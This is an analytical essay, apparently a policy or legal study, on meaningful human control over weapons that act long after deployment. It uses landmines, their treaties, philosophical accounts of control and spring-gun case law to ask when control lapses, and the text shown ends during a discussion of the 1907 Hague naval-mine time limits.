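# Meaningful human control over AI that acts long after deployment: what landmines and their regulation show

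## What is a victim-activated weapon, and is it an autonomous one?

A landmine is a munition that soldiers place under, on or near the ground, and that explodes when a person or vehicle touches it or comes close. Disarmament lawyers call such a device victim-activated because the person it harms also sets it off. When it explodes, the soldier who laid it may be a few hundred metres away, or may have retired or died.

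States began writing rules for victim-activated weapons in 1907, when a conference at The Hague dealt with naval mines. The two main treaties on landmines are Amended Protocol II (1996), which restricts mines without banning them, and the Mine Ban Treaty (1997), also known as the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Amended Protocol II belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty whose members decide by consensus. CCW diplomats have also spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons, which find and strike targets without an operator. Both mines and autonomous weapons can act long after a person decides to use them, possibly with nobody watching. Lawyers disagree about whether this similarity makes a mine an autonomous weapon, and treaty drafters have chosen wording that leads to different answers.

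### From laying to explosion

One example is a small pressure mine meant for people on foot. Its plastic case holds a main charge of high explosive, a detonator, and a striker (a firing pin under spring tension) that a catch holds back. A plate or rubber cover on top transfers pressure to the catch. A safety pin blocks the mechanism during transport. The soldier digs a shallow hole, sets the mine in it, pulls the pin and covers the mine with soil. Some designs arm only after a few minutes so that the soldier can get clear. Once the mine is armed, any load above the threshold presses the plate down and releases the catch. The striker then hits the detonator, which fires the main charge. This takes a fraction of a second and needs no battery.

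The last human decision is the latest moment at which a person able to stop the device chose to let it act. For a mine that the laying party cannot revisit, this is when someone pulls the pin. But an army that still holds the ground and has a map of its mines can remove them, so the last decision comes later, when a commander withdraws and leaves them armed. A deminer who finds a mine years later can still disable it, but failing to find a mine is not a decision to let it act. The waiting time is the time between the last human decision and the harm. A persistent mine, which has no mechanism to end its active life, has a waiting time limited only by the slow decay of its parts.

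Anti-personnel mines react to a footstep or a tug on a tripwire, and a child's weight is enough to set off many of them. Anti-vehicle mines carry far more explosive. Their pressure fuzes usually need a load well above a hundred kilograms, so a person can normally walk over one unharmed. Other anti-vehicle fuzes use a tilt rod, a thin mast that a vehicle's hull pushes over, or a magnetic sensor that responds to a mass of steel. Naval mines float on a mooring or lie on the seabed, and explode on contact with a hull or in response to a ship's magnetic field, noise or pressure wave. Amended Protocol II excludes anti-ship mines, and the two landmine treaties have little to do with them.

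An operator watches the ground and fires a command-detonated device by wire or radio, so the last human decision comes seconds before the explosion. The American Claymore, a curved plate of explosive that throws steel balls in one direction, can be fired by hand or rigged to a tripwire. The Mine Ban Treaty bans it only when it is rigged to a tripwire, although the steel and the explosive are the same in both cases.

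### The rules of attack and the demand for control

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, governs every mine and every autonomous weapon, even where a treaty adds further rules. Under the rule of distinction, fighters must distinguish civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objects, and attack only combatants and military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm an attacker should expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to spare civilians, including checking that the target is military.

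Each of these rules calls for a judgement about a particular place and moment, but a mine may explode long after the person who laid it made that judgement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes this body of law, addresses this gap in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. The ICRC argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a human activates it, meaning the point after which the system can strike without further human intervention. It cites Amended Protocol II in support, since the protocol ties several of the rules on attacks to the laying of the mine.

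This position requires whoever activates the weapon to judge beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful, "whoever or whatever may trigger such strikes", over the whole area and for as long as the weapon stays active. For a persistent mine, the duty covers a period with no end, so nobody could honestly claim to have met it. The ICRC paper does not explicitly apply the duty to persistent mines in its discussion of attacks.

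Other lawyers would place the duty to verify a target later. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) argues that the duty attaches to the particular person or object the weapon ends up engaging, so nobody can fully discharge it at activation. Aurel Sari, who teaches international law at Exeter, has in mind systems such as Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles. If the same reasoning holds for a mine, the duty lasts as long as the mine is active, with nobody there to perform it. The duty is hard to meet with a persistent mine under either position.

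The phrase "meaningful human control" entered this debate in 2013. Article 36, a British advocacy group named after the treaty provision that requires states to review new weapons, called for such control over individual attacks in a paper on British policy towards autonomous weapons. Meaningful human control means that people keep enough understanding of, and influence over, a system's use of force to be properly responsible for it. The phrase probably caught on because it let diplomats discuss what a commander must know and be able to do without first agreeing on what machine autonomy is. It was also awkward to oppose, since few governments want to defend meaningless control.

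The vagueness of "meaningful" helped the phrase "meaningful human control" gain acceptance. According to The Cove, an Australian Army journal, British defence doctrine has adopted the phrase, while the United States and NATO prefer wording about "appropriate levels" of judgement. None of these standards has an agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, American diplomats said in 2016 that their own wording was deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgement changes with the setting in which a weapon operates. That is a fair reason for a flexible standard, but it also means that the phrase alone cannot settle whether a mine is under meaningful human control. A soldier who buries a mine understands exactly how it works and chooses exactly where it goes, which sounds like control, but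 has no influence over who steps on it. Philosophers have since proposed conditions that would make the phrase easier to test.

### A weight on a plate as a target profile

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, reported in March that international forums still had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. But according to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), the predominant view is that such weapons, once activated, can select and engage targets without human input at the time. The US Department of Defense defines them in nearly the same words.

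On that wording, it is easy to argue that a mine qualifies. The ICRC's lawyers explain the mechanism using a target profile, a generalized pattern of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target. The readings may be heat, shape, speed, sound, a radar signature or weight. After activation, anything that fits the pattern triggers the strike. For a pressure mine, the whole profile would be a weight above a certain threshold on the spot where the mine lies. Nothing in this account requires software. The ICRC paper lists mines alongside loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) and close-in guns like Phalanx, and calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons.

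The US rules, by contrast, exclude mines. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets out who must approve an autonomous weapon and what it must be able to do. Its opening section lists seven exclusions, and the fifth is the single word "Mines". The first version, the department's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), also excluded them. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days. Gallego (2026), a letter from a US senator to the Secretary of Defense, dates the memorandum to 5 June.

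The list of exclusions comes without reasons, so any explanation for including mines is a guess. They may have been excluded because they already had rules of their own, since the United States has kept a separate landmine policy since the 1990s and is a party to Amended Protocol II. The drafters may also have thought of mines as dumb munitions, as they listed them alongside unguided munitions and unexploded ordnance. Some entries are there only for clarity, such as autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which a policy on weapons could hardly have covered anyway. Mines may be another such entry, so their exclusion doesn't show that the Pentagon thought its definition would otherwise cover them.

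The exclusion matters in practice. The 2023 directive requires an autonomous weapon to finish its engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or ask an operator for input. Trained operators must also have clear procedures for switching its functions off. The directive does not assess mines against these requirements, but a persistent pressure mine has no time limit, cannot ask an operator for input and cannot be switched off from a distance. Had the directive covered mines, they would have been the simplest weapons within its scope and among the least able to comply.

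The better arguments for not counting mines as autonomous weapons concern the word "select". On Sari's account of ordinary usage, selecting means comparing several candidates by some criteria and deciding on one of them. A pressure mine has a criterion but compares nothing, because it explodes under the first thing heavy enough. If selection means choosing among alternatives, a mine engages targets without selecting them and so meets only half of the usual definition.

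I'm less sure how much weight this can carry once one looks at how acknowledged autonomous weapons work.

Sari also reports that most specialists work on the assumption that these weapons do not define their own targets either. Operators set a profile in advance, and the system matches sensor data against it. Just Security notes that the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to find and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s, is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Its profile is a radar signal, whereas a mine's is a weight. The Harpy also searches for its target, while a mine lies still. The person who lays a mine therefore knows where it will strike, but the person who launches a Harpy has a much better idea of when.

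A more practical objection is that the label explains little. A War on the Rocks article on anti-vehicle mines argues that autonomy is a function almost any weapon can have, and that treating autonomous weapons as a separate class is a "non-starter". On this view, one should ask which steps a device performs without a person. A pressure mine performs only the sensing and firing.

That approach also shows where the comparison with AI weapons fails. Much of the worry about AI in weapons is that a system that learns after activation may behave in ways its user cannot predict or explain. A pressure mine's behaviour is easy to understand, but its user cannot foresee who will be there when it goes off. The same is true of the Harpy and a drone with machine vision. The ICRC's inclusive reading is therefore more useful for questions about control across a long delay, though mines are of little help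 with questions about machine learning.

### Design purpose or capability

Anti-vehicle mines that a person can set off are hard to classify. Amended Protocol II defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person. A mine built mainly against vehicles therefore escapes the stricter anti-personnel rules even if someone on foot can trigger it. Several governments said the word "primarily" was there only to keep anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which explode when somebody tries to lift or tamper with the mine, from being classed as anti-personnel. Critics saw a wider gap, since a manufacturer could describe a dual-purpose mine as primarily anti-vehicle.

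A year later the Mine Ban Treaty dropped the adverb "primarily", so a mine designed for use against both people and vehicles falls under the ban. Under a separate sentence, a vehicle mine does not become an anti-personnel mine merely because it has an anti-handling device, provided that the device reacts to tampering or other intentional disturbance. But the treaty kept the word "designed", and its parties disagree about mines that were intended only for vehicles but have fuzes that a person can set off. Some hold that such a mine is anti-personnel whatever its label, while others read the treaty as not covering any anti-vehicle mines.

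In September 2026 the CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons adopted a characterization that depends less on a weapon's purpose than the definition in either mine treaty does. Paragraph 25 of its report, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes and analyses, covers a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. According to an automatic UN transcript, which is not an official record, the chair told delegates before adoption that neither a system's intended purpose nor its main function decides whether the characterization covers it. He said the group had considered proposals in those terms but had not adopted them.

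The table shows whether a mine would count as anti-personnel under each of the three tests. The last column is a thought experiment, since paragraph 25 is about autonomous weapons and does not define anti-personnel mines.

| Device | "Primarily designed" (Amended Protocol II) | "Designed" (Mine Ban Treaty) | "Capable of" (borrowed from paragraph 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle mine that no walker can set off | No | No | No |
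| Vehicle mine with a tilt rod or tripwire that a walker can disturb | Probably not | Disputed | Yes |
| Vehicle mine with an anti-handling device | No | No, by express exemption | Yes |
| Mine built against both vehicles and people | Depends on the main purpose | Yes | Yes |

Outsiders can check whether a weapon meets a capability test. Investigators can put a load on a pressure plate and see what happens, whereas evidence of purpose is largely in the maker's files. But a capability test would also cover the anti-handling devices that governments took care to protect in both mine treaties, which suggests that such wording would have met considerable resistance in 1996 or 1997.

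Paragraph 25 itself raises a different question, whether it covers the same vehicle mine. The mine's maker could not avoid coverage by saying that it is meant to destroy trucks, because the explosion can kill the driver. Nor would it help that the mine sometimes wrecks an empty vehicle, because use without loss of life already did not exclude a system in the 2025 drafts that Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* follows. A government could still contest the paragraph's verbs and argue, much as Sari's account of selection would allow, that a pressure fuze neither identifies nor selects anything. That would be harder to argue for a mine that tells a tank from a lorry by the sound of its engine.

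When delegates asked about the expression "specific group of targets", the chair explained that it means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. Limiting a weapon to a class of targets, within which the system finds its own, does not take it outside the characterization. By that reasoning, a commander who lays mines against one known tank column has still laid them against a class, because the fuze will respond just as readily to another heavy vehicle, whoever is driving it.

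The definition's breadth causes more trouble with modern systems. Earlier drafts, including the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components, but the final version requires only that the parts operate together. Sari, who also wrote the EJIL: Talk! analysis, warns that a sensor somewhere in a military network might now count as part of an autonomous weapon simply because it can feed data into a strike. Supervised weapons pose a related difficulty. Just Security describes the Altius, an American drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone but whose operator must approve each strike. A test of capability would classify the drone by what it could do without that approval. There is a good case for this, since an operating procedure is easier to change than a fuze, but it groups together weapons whose last human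 decisions are quite different.

Governments may still renegotiate the wording. Commenting on the draft report in August, the ICRC (2026) called the characterization workable and urged states not to narrow it. Turkey's delegate said for the record that it is descriptive and leaves future understandings open, according to the United Nations transcript. In November the CCW's review conference declined to launch treaty negotiations, which Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to American and Russian opposition. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, notes that they did not settle its legal status.

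## What does control mean once the person who decided has left?

Whether a mine is an autonomous weapon is a separate question from whether anyone controls it. Three works did much to clarify what "meaningful human control" means: a think-tank paper from 2015, a briefing for CCW delegates from 2016 and a philosophical theory from 2018. They were written with missiles, drones and cars in mind and do not discuss landmines, so this section's conclusions about mines are inferences from them.

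For example, an army engineer buries a persistent anti-vehicle mine with a pressure fuze in a road that runs from the front line to a depot. On day 1 the villagers have fled and soldiers at a checkpoint turn back civilian traffic, so the only vehicles likely to reach the mine are enemy tanks. Three months later the army withdraws, closes the checkpoint and leaves the mine armed. Five years after the mine was laid, the war is over and buses use the road. The fuze still works as it did on day 1, and a bus is heavy enough to set it off.

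### What the person launching a weapon needs to know

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, examined weapons that armed forces already use without much controversy, such as air-to-air missiles, torpedoes and ship-defence guns. They identified three components of control from what the operators of these weapons have in common. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Third, the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, give them effective control over its use.

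Their example of a person without control is someone who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light goes on. If each press fires a weapon, a human has fired it without knowing the target or the reason. A mine's pressure fuze does much the same job as that person, so any control over the mine has to lie with whoever laid it.

Horowitz and Scharre argue that a weapon can be under human control even if nobody can call it back. A group of robotics experts had proposed in 2014 that there must always be a means of rapidly aborting an attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that this would outlaw the sling and the stone, since nobody can recall a rock in flight. They consider a "fire and forget" missile to be under control because a trained operator understands how it will behave after launch. By that standard, the mine is under control on day 1, because the engineer knows the fuze, the road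 and the likely traffic, and has made a deliberate choice.

Whether it still passes five years later depends on what the engineer's information has to cover. If it has to cover only the moment of laying, he had enough, and the explosion under the bus counts as controlled, which is hard to accept. The missile example works because the situation rarely changes between launch and impact. If the road has a one in a hundred chance of reopening to civilians in any given week, the engineer's picture of it is 99 per cent likely to be right after one week, but only about 7 per cent likely after 260 weeks (0.99 to the power of 260). The one in a hundred is invented, but with any steady chance of change, his picture will probably be wrong if the wait is long enough.

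It makes more sense to require information that covers the whole time the weapon can act. A persistent mine fails this requirement from day 1, as it would fail the ICRC's duty to judge every possible strike in advance. Horowitz and Scharre don't say this, although they count time limits on a system's operation among the design features that matter. They also argue that no definition will be adopted if it rules out weapons that armies use without controversy, but this does little to defend landmines, because their use is controversial.

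Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of the advocacy group Article 36 gave time a more explicit place. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, list four elements of control:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context;
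- timely human action, with a potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

Under the third element, a person must start the system while the information about its context is "still relevant". This limits how old the information may be when the system starts, but not how long the system may then run. The intervention may come from a person, a process or another system, and "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to hours or days, depending on the technology and the setting, with no mention of years.

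In the stricter part of their account, Roff and Moyes want human legal judgement applied to each individual attack, at the level of the commander on the spot, and they hold that a weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a human order. They concede that nobody has settled how long one attack can last. If the bus in year five is a new attack, somebody should have ordered it, and nobody did. If it belongs to the attack that began on day 1, that attack has lasted five years, and Roff and Moyes warn against stretching an attack this way because it dilutes what the commander knows until prediction is hardly possible. The mine therefore fails their test in year five on either reading. It does fairly well on day 1, because the army still holds the ground and can dig it up.

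### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapt a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. According to the theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see every reason to run out and help a stranger but be unable to do it, so the process does not respond to reasons. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but those reasons are another person's, so the process is not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which its users act, and they derive two conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts around it. The second,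 tracing, requires that its behaviour lead back to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

Tracking takes its form from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, which asks what would have happened had the facts been different. For the mine, that gives two statements:

- If an enemy tank were on the plate, the mine would explode.
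- If a vehicle that nobody may lawfully attack were on the plate, the mine would not explode.

The second statement is never true of the mine by itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but somebody then noticed that it was detecting snow, which happened to be in most of the wolf pictures. The mine detects weight, and on day 1 the heavy vehicles on the road happen to be tanks. A perfect record on such a road is no evidence that the mine can tell a tank from a bus.

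But their theory covers the whole arrangement of devices, people and surroundings. They suggest that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful human control if planners gave it a separate lane. By the same reasoning, the mine, the road and the checkpoint can together satisfy tracking on day 1, because the checkpoint would stop a bus before it reached the plate. The arrangement stops tracking when the checkpoint closes in the third month, even though the device has not changed, no civilian has come back, and the first bus may be years away. If the road had been empty but had no checkpoint, the arrangement would not have tracked even on day 1, though nobody would have been hurt.

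Tracking can also fail when knowledge is lost. In a footnote, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a fuel gauge that always reads ten per cent too high. It tracks the fuel level for a crew who know about the error, but not for a new crew who don't. Similarly, an army unit that knows where its mines are can keep its lorries off them, but a unit that takes over without receiving the map can't, even though the road and the mines haven't changed.

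The paper leaves open whose reasons the system has to track, requiring only that they be human, and accepts an uncomfortable result. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions, because the weapon does what he wants and he knows it. So if the mine's owner had meant to keep everyone off the road for good, buses included, the mine would still track his reasons in year five. Control in this sense would make him clearly guilty, but it wouldn't make the mine any safer. Another philosophical paper, *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, rejects this kind of result and argues that a system must track normative reasons, the ones that actually count in favour of an action. On that view, the mine fails to track the right reasons in year five, whatever its owner wanted.

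Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, added a scale for sorting reasons, from proximal ones, which are simple and close to the system's behaviour, to distal ones such as plans, laws and values. Their main example is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road. The car responded to the driver's immediate wish to let go of the controls, but it could not respond to his more distal wish to arrive alive, because it did not detect the lorry or the fact that he was not ready to take over. The same scale can be applied to the mine.

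| Reason, from proximal to distal | Tank on day 1 | Bus five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Explode when something heavy presses the plate | Served | Served |
| Stop traffic on this road | Served | Served, but nobody wants it any more |
| Keep enemy armour away from the depot | Served | No longer applies |
| Defend the region | Served | Defeated |
| Spare civilians, as the law requires | Respected | Defeated |

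The fuze can respond only to what is in the top row. The other rows happen to agree with it on day 1, but by year five they no longer do.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that delay alone does not undermine control. A vehicle on Mars that receives a steering command some 14 minutes late still responds to its controller's most proximal intentions. This is right about Mars but offers little reassurance about mines. The Mars controller can send a new command whenever the situation changes, with about the same delay each time, whereas the engineer gave the mine a single command and cannot send another.

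Tracing does better over long periods, because philosophers developed it for cases in which the decisive choice came earlier. A drunk driver may be incapable of judgement at the moment of the crash but still responsible for it because of the earlier decision to drink and drive. We can likewise trace the explosion in year five to the engineer and to the commander who left the mine armed, both of whom knew what it could do. But for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, tracing also requires that there always be people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent unwanted outcomes. In year five, there may be nobody left who could prevent the next explosion, even though we can trace the last one. Who owes what to the passengers is a separate question for liability law.

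### Four things that run out at different times

Losing control over the mine means losing at least four separate things, and not all at the same time.

Knowledge of the surroundings starts to go out of date as soon as the unit leaves, but this usually happens slowly, and somebody can update it with a visit or a satellite image. The mines' purpose may end overnight, when a ceasefire begins or the front moves, while that knowledge is still current. After that, even a mine that works perfectly is dangerous and has no benefit.

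An army mostly loses the ability to intervene when it withdraws, though it may regain it by returning with an accurate map and a clearance team. Authority to act belongs to an office, so when the engineer who held it retires, it can pass to the officer who takes over the sector. It can also pass to an enemy who ends up governing the road.

The word "control" hides how these losses combine. The retired engineer may see the bus on television and know that a mine is under the road. He could perhaps telephone someone, but he has no authority to send a clearance team. The new government has the authority and the access but no map of the mines. The bus company knows the timetable but has never heard of the mine. Nobody is in control, although together they have nearly everything that control requires. Sharing information would do more good here than better judgement by any of them.

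The same distinction helps to sort the three accounts. Horowitz and Scharre emphasise knowledge at the time of the decision most, and Roff and Moyes add the ability to intervene. Only tracking deals directly with the loss of purpose, because it makes control depend on whether anyone still has a reason for the explosion. None of them covers the transfer of authority between organisations in much depth, perhaps because that seldom happens while a missile is in the air.

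### When the attack takes place

In law, what the engineer and his commander should have known depends on when the attack happens. Additional Protocol I of 1977, one of the main treaties on the conduct of war, defines attacks in Article 49 as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". This definition is hard to apply to a mine, because laying it involves no violence at the time and nobody is acting when it explodes.

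According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on that article, the drafters discussed mines and generally felt that an attack occurs whenever a laid mine directly endangers a person. The timing of the attack therefore depends on when someone is in danger, rather than on when the mine is laid or explodes. A mine under an empty road arguably endangers nobody directly, so the attack would begin when a vehicle comes near, and begin again with the next one. The commentary records only a general feeling among negotiators and doesn't work out these consequences.

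Article 57 contains the rule of precautions, and the United Kingdom declared on ratifying the protocol that commanders have to decide on the information reasonably available to them at the relevant time. If that time is when the mine is laid, an investigator would ask what the engineer's commander knew on day 1, and would probably find in the commander's favour because the road carried only tanks. If it is when the mine explodes, the target is a bus that nobody has checked, so the attack is unlawful, but no attacker is there who could have checked. Article 57 also obliges those in charge to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. If the attack ended when the engineer filled in the hole, an army that later hears about the buses has no attack to cancel, and this particular duty does not apply.

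The ICRC's more recent position, which dates the attack from activation, avoids part of the problem by relying entirely on the first judgement. Amended Protocol II had already done something similar for mines by applying its rule against indiscriminate use to their placement. Article 3(10) also requires all feasible precautions to protect civilians. The circumstances it lists for judging feasibility include the short-term and long-term effect of mines on local civilians "for the duration of the minefield", possible protective measures such as monitoring, the availability of alternatives, and the short-term and long-term military need for the minefield.

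Under this rule, a commander on day 1 cannot defend the mine by pointing out that only tanks use the road today. He has to consider who is likely to use the road for as long as the mine stays live. On most roads that is likely to include civilians, since people come home after wars and need transport. He doesn't have to foresee the number 12 bus in particular, but he does need a plan to remove or deactivate the mine before civilians return.

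The article still has two weaknesses. It defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances "ruling at the time", including military considerations, but never says which time. Its mention of monitoring suggests that the duty continues after the mines are laid, which would make sense for a minefield that an army still holds. Once the army has left, little may be feasible, so the duty may require little. A commander could then reduce his later obligations by leaving, unless we also judge the decision to leave. There is a good case for judging it, because it is the last human decision about this mine.

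### What an absent owner may do by device

Courts faced a domestic version of this problem when landowners set spring guns, which fire when a trespasser touches a wire. In Ilott v Wilkes (1820), an English court ruled against a man who had been shot while gathering nuts in a wood. He knew the wood had spring guns, though not where, and the judges held that he had accepted the risk. In Bird v Holbrook (1828), the owner of a walled tulip garden in Bristol had put up no warning because he wanted to catch a thief. The gun instead shot a young man who had climbed in by daylight to fetch a neighbour's peahen, and he won his case. By then, an Act of 1827 had made it a crime to set a spring gun with intent to kill or seriously injure trespassers, except to protect a dwelling house at night.

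The clearest example of the principle behind the later law is Katko v Briney, which the Supreme Court of Iowa decided in 1971. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse that thieves kept entering. They wired a shotgun to a bedroom door, and about five weeks later it shot Marvin Katko in the leg when he came to steal old bottles. The court upheld an award of 30,000 dollars against the Brineys. Under this principle, an owner who is away may not use a mechanical device to do what he could not lawfully do if he were present, and he could not lawfully shoot someone to protect some bottles.

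The test is whether a person standing there would have been allowed to fire, and applying it does not require a theory of control. A soldier beside the road with an anti-tank rocket could lawfully have fired at the tank on day 1, but not at the bus in year five. The mine therefore fails the test in year five, as the shotgun in the bedroom does, because a person in its place would not have been allowed to fire.

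It is less clear how far the principle reaches. Taken strictly, it means a device may never do what its owner could not lawfully do, so a mine that cannot recognise surrender is unlawful from day 1, even against tanks. A tank's crew might be trying to surrender, and a soldier who saw this would have to hold his fire, but a fuze cannot detect it. States have not applied the principle that strictly. They allow anti-vehicle mines under Amended Protocol II, and so accept some harm that a soldier on the spot would have avoided.

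Read loosely, the principle makes the justification for a device depend on who happens to trigger it. The trial judge in Katko told the jury that a spring gun could be justified against a trespasser who was committing a violent felony or endangering life. The Brineys would then have been justified if a murderer had opened the door, though they would have done nothing differently. California's Supreme Court refused to let the owner's justification depend on chance in People v Ceballos (1974), after a pistol wired to a garage door shot a teenage burglar in the face. It noted that an owner who is present may realise there is no need to shoot. A workable reading for mines lies somewhere between these two. The person who sets the device must have good grounds to expect that, for as long as it stays armed, it will strike only what he would have been entitled to strike in person. That is close to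 Article 3(10), but without the allowance for what is feasible.

A farmhouse differs from a war in other ways too. The law of armed conflict lets soldiers kill enemy combatants without warning, whereas the Brineys had only property to defend. Nor does the reasoning in Ilott about accepted risk apply to villagers, who may know there are mines nearby but still have to get to market. But one provision of the 1827 Act does fit mines. It treated anyone who took over land and knowingly left someone else's spring gun in place as having set the gun. By the same reasoning, a government that has never heard of the mine in the road makes no new decision about it, but one that learns of the mine and is able to remove it makes a new decision by leaving it there.

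### Objections

Some military lawyers think all this is more than control requires, because careful decisions in advance are enough. Mark Roorda, whose argument Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, holds that commanders keep sufficient control over an autonomous weapon if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before launching it. He argues that following the procedures ensures the weapon will operate only where it behaves as intended, and that commanders who don't follow them are clearly to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require closeness in time or space, but they question whether commanders can make the assessment the procedures require. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider, including the weapon's range, the presence of civilians and whether the staff could deactivate it immediately.

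The objection from changing circumstances is stronger for mines. In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticise a Dutch proposal to locate human control at the planning stage. They accept that it may work for fixed targets that planners know and can map. It works badly for a weapon that loiters, because the conditions that justified activating it may change while it is still searching. Their longer report, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, concludes that a weapon which selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after activation is incompatible with meaningful human control. A mine that nobody watches would be such a weapon, if triggering a fuze counts as selecting a target.

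That conclusion seems too sweeping for the mine on day 1, when the army holds the road and its information is a few hours old. Advance planning is a reasonable form of control as long as the plan's assumptions remain true and someone would notice if they didn't. Roorda's argument therefore supports short waiting times much better than long ones, and it doesn't support waiting times with no set limit.

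The political theorist Elke Schwarz (2018) doubts that meaningful human control is possible in practice. Her post on an ICRC blog, *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, gives three reasons. People tend to trust computers too readily and stop looking for contrary evidence. AI systems can use only what someone has turned into data, and they interpret the present based on the past. The weapons also act too fast for anyone to intervene.

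Schwarz's first reason has little to do with mines, which have no screen to trust. Her second applies fully, because a pressure fuze registers only weight and the decision to lay the mine rests on what someone knew about the road five years ago. Her third is about speed, and the mine has the opposite problem, since someone had 1,800 days to step in. Whether the wait is long or very short, no person is able to judge at the moment the weapon goes off. But a long wait allows a remedy, because an army can inspect a minefield every week, while a gun that fires within seconds leaves no time for review. Schwarz's pessimism is therefore better founded for fast systems than for slow ones, where control more often fails because nobody was given the job.

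Holland Michel (2026) argues in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* that a user can have every means of control, including a kill switch, without any duty to use it. An army that keeps a perfect map of its mines in an archive is in the same position. His larger complaint is that "meaningful" is too vague to be of practical use, and he proposes "mindful" control instead, with a user who is present, attentive and deliberate. This may be an improvement for weapons with an operator, but it settles little for the mine. The engineer was probably very attentive while he handled the detonator, but that did not protect the bus.

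Critics have called "meaningful human control" vague since the debate began. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a definition the phrase could become "an empty platitude". Roff and Moyes answer that the word "meaningful" only marks where governments must define what they require. They add that telling armies simply to obey the law is no more precise, since the law depends on terms like "attack" that can be stretched. The trouble over Article 49 supports their point.

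Researchers have partly filled this gap. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, says that a user must have reasonable certainty about a weapon's effects and be able to limit them as the law requires. It recommends combining limits on the weapon, including how long it operates, with control over the surroundings and human supervision, all of which an inspector could check in the field.

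Under all three accounts, the mine can count as controlled on day 1, at least while the checkpoint stands, and none gives a good reason to call it controlled in year five. Their vagueness causes the most trouble between those dates. In the fourth month, when the soldiers have left and the villagers have not yet returned, the accounts lead to different conclusions. A lenient reader of Horowitz and Scharre could still find control, because the commander's information is recent and so far correct. The tracking condition already fails, because nothing would now stop a bus from reaching the mine. For Roff and Moyes, the answer would depend on whether anyone could still intervene in time. None of the accounts provides a limit in days, which anyone writing a rule for mines has to choose.

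## Can a timer take the person's place?

The first states to choose a limit set it at one hour, at The Hague in 1907. Mines from the Russo-Japanese War, which had ended two years earlier, had come loose and kept sinking merchant ships and fishing boats in peacetime. Hague Convention VIII, whose text the U.S. State Department publishes, forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. The hour does not begin while the crew stays close enough to destroy its mines. The crew makes the last human decision when it sails away, and the mines may then stay dangerous for at most an hour.

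Anchored mines have no such time limit. They must become harmless as soon as they break loose, but a mine that stays on its mooring may remain live for as long as its parts last. The delegates relied instead on promises from belligerents, who undertake to do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless "within a limited time". If belligerents stop watching the mines, they must tell shipowners and foreign governments where the danger zones are, but only once military needs allow. After the war, each power must do its utmost to remove its own mines, and must tell its former enemy where it laid anchored mines off that enemy's coast.

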